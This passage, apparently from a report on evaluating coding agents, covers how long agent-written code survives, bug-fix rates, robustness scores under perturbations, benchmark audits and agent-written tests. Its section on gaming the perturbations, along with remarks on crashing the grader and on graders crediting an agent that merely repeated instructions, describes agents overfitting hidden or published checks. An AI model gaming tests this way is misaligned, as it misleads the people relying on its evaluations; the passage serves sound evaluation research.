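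The finding that lines from supervised agents last at least as long as human lines is well supported. It comes mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. The results for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were too uncertain to show a difference. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold, and Devin's code might be better or worse than people's.

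People also made most of the later changes to agent code under every method. This seems to conflict with the finding that agents make 70% of the fixes to their own merges, but Rahman and colleagues counted all changes, not only fixes. They also searched each project's full history, so they would not have missed changes by people absent from AIDev.

The claim that agent code needs more bug fixes is less certain. The researchers classified 5,303 commits by purpose, using keyword rules and three language models. On a human-labelled sample, the models agreed with the labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. After the researchers corrected for the models' errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that modified each group's code. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on this data, they again found no overall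 difference in how long code lasted, but the result for bug fixes depended on the classifier.

One piece of evidence points the other way. In the labelled sample, fixes accounted for 28.1% of the changes to supervised agents' code and 21.1% of the changes to human code. The gap was not significant after correcting for two comparisons, and the models showed no such gap in the commits that people had not labelled.

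A small excess of repairs could go unnoticed in a survival study. Roughly a quarter of all lines change within months, mostly for reasons other than bugs, while only a few per cent of merges receive a verified fix within 30 days. The extra 13 fixes per 1,000 merges would barely affect the total number of changes.

### Why merged code is hard to compare

Agents may get easier tasks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues compared agent and human code within the same project and the same type of task, such as bug fixes or new features. This moved the hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.87, so the type of task explains only a little of the difference. But the same label can cover a bug fix that takes five minutes and one that takes a week.

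Whether code gets modified also depends on which file it is in. Adjusting for each file's age and recent activity moved the ratio to 0.88. In a separate test on agents' files, a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether someone would modify it than the code itself was. An agent that mostly writes new test files will seem to produce durable code, because people seldom edit those files.

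Maintainers also reject many bad patches before the comparison begins. In the Python projects, they merged about 85% of human pull requests, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that the probability of a merge was 73.5% for Codex and 43.0% for Devin. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent pull requests and found that people had made some of the important changes in 22% of them and all of the important changes in another 6%. These studies therefore measure what agents and their reviewers produce together, and a team that merges everything an agent submits should expect worse results.

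The effect of review is hard to separate from the difficulty of the task. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, agent merges that had taken ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix afterwards, and those with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds. Hard tasks probably lead to more commits, more discussion and more mistakes, while reviewing code is unlikely to cause bugs.

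The human group may include code written with AI. Rahman and colleagues found signs of undisclosed AI use in about 5.5% of the human pull requests they checked, and many uses leave no sign. This would make human and agent code look more alike than they are.

Agent code is also younger. The typical pull request from a supervised agent merged in June 2025, and the typical human one in April. A survival study compares lines at the same age, but lines merged in different months reach that age at different points in a project's schedule, perhaps before a major release for one group and after it for the other. When the researchers compared only supervised-agent and human code that had merged into the same project in the same month, the hazard ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Few months contained both kinds of code, so this result doesn't confirm or rule out an advantage for agents.

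Newer pull requests can also seem less buggy because people have had less time to find their bugs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues saw the share of bug-inducing agent pull requests fall between the second and third quarters, and suggest that agents or their reviewers may have improved. The shorter time for finding bugs could also explain the drop.

Many modifications do not fix bugs. In one project, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written. Nearly all the changes were to formatting, names or values. A survival study would count 128 modified lines, and a keyword classifier would label them bug fixes. Across the whole dataset, 18.8% of the edits to a line's content changed only its spacing.

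Long survival is just as ambiguous. A line may last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to touch it.

### Slow defects and newer agents

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted verified fixes within 30 days, and half of them arrived in the first week. These quick fixes probably addressed mistakes like Version A's, which ordinary use soon exposes. Defects that take longer to surface would fall outside the 30-day window. The median of 88 days before repair in Patel and colleagues' collection and the 104-day average for latent mutants are both much longer than 30 days.

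The overall ratio of agent to human fixes could therefore be quite different from the first month's. Suppose 60 in every 1,000 human merges contain a defect that takes longer than 30 days to surface. If the figure for agents is also 60, agent merges would need about 97 fixes per 1,000 in total and human merges about 83, a ratio of 1.2. If the figure for agents is 120, the ratio is 1.9. The 30-day results give no reason to favour either figure.

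The length of a study can change which group looks better. In the re-analysis, slightly more agent lines than human lines had changed after 30 days, though this difference could easily be chance. After about 45 to 60 days, more human lines had changed. This may help explain why Popescu and colleagues, who stopped after three weeks, found that human code lasted longer. Most later modifications are not repairs, so the longer survival of agent code after two months doesn't show that it has fewer slow defects.

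A better study would verify fixes for at least a year and include every pull request in each project. It would also cover files that the original patch did not edit. If Version C fails because another part of the program starts passing it dictionaries, a developer might fix the calling code without changing `unique`.

Another problem for such a study is that the agents keep changing. The agent pull requests in the follow-up and survival studies date from December 2024 to July 2025. Of the 4,505 that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could follow for a full 30 days, Codex and Devin wrote 79% and Claude Code wrote only 63. By early 2026, Claude Code accounted for half of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus could trace to an agent. Their method misses nearly all of Codex's work, but the mix of agents has clearly shifted.

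By the time an agent's code has been followed for a year, the agent may be obsolete. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but developers may also give them harder tasks and review the results less carefully, so the rate of repairs could rise or fall.

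## Scoring robustness without rejecting good patches

Unlike repair records, perturbations give results on the day a patch arrives. They are deliberate changes to a patch's inputs, environment or surrounding code, and a robustness score summarises how many patches survive them:

robustness = passing patches that survive a stated set of perturbations / all passing patches

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes today's tests on 80. Testers then run those 80 patches on new inputs, on much larger inputs and with newer libraries, and 48 pass every check. The agent's robustness score is 48/80, or 60%. This score excludes the 20 tasks the agent failed, so it should be reported with the resolve rate. Otherwise, an agent that solved only ten easy tasks, nine of them robustly, would look better at 90%.

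### Comparing with the reference patch

A score of 60% could mean that the agent writes brittle code or that the perturbations are harsh. To tell which, testers can run the developers' patches for the same 80 tasks under the same perturbations. If 72 of those patches survive (90%), the agent is 30 percentage points behind. If only 50 survive (62.5%), the agent's patches are about as robust as the developers'.

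Pairing the two patches for each task gives more detail than the totals do. Suppose the 80 tasks divide like this:

| | Reference patch survives | Reference patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's patch survives | 46 | 2 |
| Agent's patch fails | 26 | 6 |

paired difference = (2 − 26) / 80 = −30 percentage points

The 26 tasks where only the developers' reference patch survives are the best places to look for latent defects, because that patch shows survival was possible. Someone still has to check that the reference patch isn't far more complex than the agent's. In the 6 tasks where both patches fail, the perturbation may require something that no sound patch would have provided.

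In SWE-Maintain's paired runs, 28 tasks had different outcomes, split 26 to 2. Chance alone would split them about evenly, and by McNemar's test it would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a million.

Separate scores for each type of perturbation are more useful than the total. These made-up figures are consistent with the example:

| Perturbation | Agent's patches that survive | Reference patches that survive | Difference in points |
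|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | 62 of 80 | 78 of 80 | −20 |
| Larger inputs | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 | −10 |
| Newer libraries | 74 of 80 | 75 of 80 | −1 |
| All three | 48 of 80 | 72 of 80 | −30 |

This agent needs improvement on unusual inputs, but its code handles library upgrades about as well as the developers' code does. The total doesn't show this difference. Similarly, versions A, B and C of `unique` would all fail a set that included separated duplicates, a million numbers and a list of dictionaries, though each would fail for a different reason. Adding a perturbation can lower the total but never raise it, so totals are comparable only if they come from the same set of perturbations. A team that has estimated the expected loss from each kind of failure can use those estimates to weight the rows.

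### Repeated runs

An agent may write Version B of `unique` today and Version C tomorrow, so one patch per task is a small sample of what it does. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three agent programs on 642 tasks, once per combination. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model explained 2.7%, and the agent program explained 0.3%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run.

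With *k* runs per task, the variance of an average score is roughly proportional to

0.32 + 0.65/*k*

This is 0.97 for one run and 0.45 for five, so five runs would make the interval at most about a third narrower. The gain could be smaller because repetition reduces only the effect of luck, and Dan and colleagues, with one run per combination, couldn't separate luck from a model's strengths on particular tasks.

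Tests can also give different results on the same patch. Dan and colleagues found a test tool that started up to 128 parallel processes on small files and crashed before running anything. Counting such a crash as a failure penalizes the patch for a fault in the test setup, but if the run is dropped, an agent could improve its score by writing code that crashes the grader. It is safer to repeat the test and report any result that stays unclear as a separate number. Timeouts need particular care because in a scale test a timeout is the failure the tester is looking for, while elsewhere it may only mean that the machine was busy.

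### Intervals grouped by repository

Tasks from the same repository tend to have similar results, just as lines of merged code in the same project tend to change together. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is how strongly results within a repository resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With ten tasks per repository and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Ignoring this, the 95% interval for the 30-point gap runs from about −41 to −19. With the correction, it runs from −49 to −11. The agent is still behind, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

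Testers can also use a bootstrap to calculate the interval without estimating ρ. They draw eight repositories at random, allowing repeats, and take every task from each one. They then recalculate the paired difference, repeat the process thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Even this interval is rough with so few repositories. The problem is common. For example, all the tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 repositories.

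### When a check rejects a good patch

In the example so far, every failure is the patch's fault. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 patches are bad, and that the checks reject 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad patches | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good patches | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Only 16 of the 24 rejections are right, so the checks' precision is 67%. They catch 80% of the bad patches, which is their recall. Filtering cuts the share of bad patches from 20% to about 5%, but it also rejects eight good patches.

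Precision depends on how many patches were bad to begin with:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Here *p* is the share of patches that are bad, *r* is the recall and *w* is the share of good patches that the checks wrongly reject. If agents improve until only 5 patches in 100 are bad, the same checks catch 4 of them and reject 9.5 good patches on average, so precision falls to 30%.

Wrongful rejection also distorts estimates of how often agents write bad patches. In the example, a reader who took the 24 rejections at face value would overestimate the share of bad patches. If *R* is the share of patches rejected, the corrected estimate is

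*p* = (*R* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The correction is sensitive to error in the estimated false-rejection rate. If the checks really reject 15% of good patches, the same 24 rejections imply that about 14% of patches are bad.

To estimate *r* and *w*, testers need patches of known quality, including both good solutions that work in different ways and deliberately bad ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind in which some grading programs gave credit to an agent that only repeated each instruction.

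The reference patch can't supply *w* on its own. Test writers often discard any test that the reference patch fails, so the reference survives 100% of the time, while every test that wrongly requires one of its details counts against the agent. The 90% baseline in the example is meaningful only if the testers wrote their tests from the issue and kept the valid ones that the reference failed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a similar trap. If the reference program also generates the expected answers, it is being compared with itself, and its mistakes can go unnoticed indefinitely.

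One protection is to run each new test on several good patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a rule that keeps a test only if it accepts the reference patch and every other patch that two families of models had not labelled wrong. The rule left 493 tests on 143 tasks. It can also discard good tests, because if the models overlook a wrong patch, any test that catches it is removed. The labels were also imperfect. When two people checked 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

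Some failures remain undecided because the issue doesn't specify what the program should do. Suppose reviewers find that, of the 32 failures in the main example, 20 are real, 4 are wrongful and 8 are undecided. The agent's robustness is then between 65% and 75%, depending on how many of the undecided failures are real. The reference patch's failures need the same review, or the comparison will unfairly favor the agent.

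A filter that does well in one evaluation can still make repair tools perform worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the record of PATCH-SIM, which filters patches from older repair tools by rejecting any that change too much about how passing tests run. In its first evaluation, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones. But it also rejected 16 of 194 patches that developers had written. In a later experiment with ten repair tools, a tool's top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without the filter and 127 with it.

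### What audits of SWE-bench found

Existing benchmarks often reject good patches. Of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in a function for finding roots. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked for all three, so models often failed after fixing the bug described.

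OpenAI chose those tasks because a model kept failing them, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Its second audit covered all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

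Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For most of the repaired tasks, the main problem was in the grading setup, such as a program that misread the test results. In 141 cases, the tests required something that the instructions didn't mention. In one of these, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions implied that an application with no readable name should appear as `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

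To validate a repair, a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1%. These scores show that many earlier failures came from flaws in the benchmark, but not that the patches are robust, because the engineers left the hidden tests almost unchanged and removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing better tests.

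The smaller audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 defects in one benchmark's checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the 28. A grader who sees an agent fail should therefore read the test before blaming the agent. If a new test fails patches from nearly every agent, the test may well be defective.

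### Tests that have to accept and reject

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measures both kinds of mistake in tests that agents write. The benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches submitted by agents, of which 27,749 had passed the official tests and 54,830 had failed. For each task, an agent reads the issue and the unrepaired code and writes a set of tests. The researchers then run those tests on the unrepaired code, the reference patch and every other patch for the task.

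| Model | Reproduces the bug | Rejects incorrect patches | Accepts correct patches | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

A test reproduces the bug if it fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the reference patch. Many benchmarks of test writing check only this. The last column counts only tasks where the tests also classified every other patch correctly. This standard is strict because the average task has 133 patches. Tests with an independent 99% chance of classifying each patch correctly would get all 133 right only 26% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in this column may be due to chance, since it succeeded alone on 32 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded alone on 24.

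The middle columns are more useful for judging a filter. If 20 of 100 patches were bad, tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's rates would catch about 18 of them and fail to accept about 40 good ones, so fewer than a third of the rejections would be correct. This estimate may be too pessimistic for everyday work, because the benchmark leaves out tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce and gives no credit when a test run has no clear result.

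A single test can wrongly accept one patch and wrongly reject another. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that fails the official tests. It also required an error when the setting was empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests call for one, so the test rejected a patch that passes the official tests. The issue didn't mention order either, so it is debatable whether accepting the first patch was a mistake.

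The labels are a serious limitation for studying latent defects, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests, and patches with latent defects pass them. An agent that wrote a test exposing such a defect would therefore lose credit for rejecting a "correct" patch. Lu, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by removing tasks whose official tests looked weak, but some of the rejections counted as wrong may still be justified.

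### Recall at a fixed precision

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one check has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, and another has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5. Both have an F1 of 0.64, but half of the first check's alarms are false, compared with a tenth of the second's. Harman and colleagues object that under F1, higher recall can make up for lower precision. In their experience at Meta, engineers who keep investigating false alarms abandon the tool, and its recall then no longer matters.

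They propose setting a minimum precision and measuring the highest recall a check can reach while meeting it. They write this as R@P and suggest R@P = 0.8, which allows at most one false alarm for every four real catches. To calculate it, testers need a check they can make stricter, for example by requiring more tests to fail before it rejects a patch. The checks in the earlier example had a precision of 67%, which is too low. Suppose a stricter rule rejects 12 of the 20 bad patches and 3 good ones. Its precision is 12/15, or 80%, and its recall at that precision is 12/20, or 60%.

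Testers can measure precision directly by following up each rejection. Harman and colleagues count a rejection as false whenever the engineer dismisses it, even if it was technically right, because it still took up the engineer's time. Testers can only estimate recall, for instance with mutants, because measuring it directly would require knowing about every bug.

The 0.8 threshold is a judgement about what engineers will tolerate. Becker and colleagues' system at Meta found serious bugs with a precision of about 20%, but engineers could dismiss its false alarms quickly. A team checking security patches might also accept lower precision.

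### Gaming the perturbations

Agents can learn to handle a published set of perturbations without learning to handle others. Suppose graders always test `unique` on a million numbers and on a short list of dictionaries. An agent trained on the results might learn to track seen items in a dictionary when every item is a number and to scan the list otherwise. Its function would survive both perturbations but still take hours on a million names.

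Experiments with visible tests show a mild version of this effect. Wu and colleagues review one in which models revised their patches until they passed a set of generated tests, and the researchers then ran hidden tests. Before the revisions, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated tests failed the hidden ones (21.8%). Afterwards, 64 of 251 did (25.5%). For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. The revisions also produced more patches that passed both sets, so the visible tests helped, but passing them became weaker evidence that a patch was correct.

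Models can also learn tests and solutions from public code. OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled while working on the task that Django had introduced a parameter with that name.

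The exact test inputs and a few whole kinds of perturbation should stay hidden. Publishing the other kinds, such as long lists, does little harm, because an agent that learns to handle every long list has learned something useful. If an agent's patches survive 90% of the published perturbations and 60% of the hidden ones, while reference patches survive 90% of both, the agent has probably learned the published set. Hiding the tests isn't enough if an agent can submit repeatedly, since each pass or fail gives it information about the tests.

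Graders also need to replace the hidden perturbations from time to time, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing every agent's patches and running each new set of tests on all of them. Publishing each retired set would let outsiders check whether it had wrongly rejected good patches.

Training a model to write such checks can also help it fix bugs in repositories it wasn't trained on. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, chosen partly because the tests accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. The model's average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%, although none of the training examples came from the benchmark's repositories. Most of the gain seems to come from practice at writing tests. With the same amount of data, choosing examples by the tests' results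 on many patches raised the rate by only 0.8 points more than choosing them by whether the tests reproduced the bug.

### How well agents write tests

Supplying new perturbations regularly takes a lot of work, and agents are an obvious source. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how strong agent-written tests are. Each agent received a detailed description of one of 165 command-line programs and had to write a complete test suite without seeing the program. The researchers then ran the suite on the real program and on an average of 74 mutants, each breaking one requirement.

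| Model | Tests that pass on the real program | Mutants killed | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |

The agents rarely misunderstood the description. Programs that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote from the same text passed about 92% of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program raised the share of mutants it killed only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its suites were too small, with about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites, and they missed combinations of inputs. For example, one program could search several files at once, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so the mutant survived.

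Other tests ran the right code but checked too little of the result. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line program. Claude Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands. Combining test suites from several models helps slightly. The suites by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone in the same count.

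These mutants were designed to be hard to kill, and 73% of them failed exactly one reference test. Goel and colleagues found that the tests agents add to their own patches caught 68% of planted bugs, which suggests that agents do better when they have one change to test instead of a whole program. In both cases, a patch that passes an agent's tests may still have many defects. The high share of valid tests is more encouraging, but the agents wrote those tests from unusually detailed descriptions. GitHub issues omit far more, and the agents in *SWEPatchTest* wrongly rejected many patches when working from them.

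### Which checks to run first

A project that can't afford every check on every patch can start with the cheapest and stop as soon as a patch clearly fails.

| Order | Check | Main cost | Evidence about agent patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rerun the project's full test suite, including tests from earlier tasks | Machine time | Good: it catches many wrong patches |
| 2 | Rerun the tests with other library versions, dates and machines | Machine time and setup | Little |
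| 3 | Run the changed functions on large inputs | A few minutes of writing | Little for repository patches |
| 4 | Generate new tests, including metamorphic relations | Model fees and reviewing failures | Good for generated tests, little for metamorphic relations |
| 5 | Have people rule on disputed failures | Hours of expert time | Good: audits overturned many automatic verdicts |
| 6 | Give an agent follow-on tasks from both starting points | Two or more agent runs per task | Mixed |

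Strong evidence supports starting with existing tests, which would have caught many of the bad patches in both Wang and colleagues' study and SWE-Maintain. Generated tests are also worth adding because they find different faults. Wu and colleagues calculate from PatchDiff's results that only 45 of the 260 patches its tests flagged had also failed the developers' tests.

Human review comes late because it takes so much time. Dan and colleagues needed 404 engineer-hours to review 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. Follow-on tasks come last because they need several agent runs, and in SWE-Maintain they revealed little about patches that had already passed every earlier test. They are more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether to merge one patch.

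The order of the second and third checks is a judgement based on the effort each takes, since nobody has measured how often agent patches fail them. A project that processes fast-growing data should run the scale tests first. The choice of perturbations, the minimum precision, the number of repeated runs and the share of tests to keep secret are also judgements. Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that could replace some of these judgements with evidence. Researchers would take a fixed set of patches and add one check at a time, recording the new faults each check finds, the good patches it rejects and the hours it takes.
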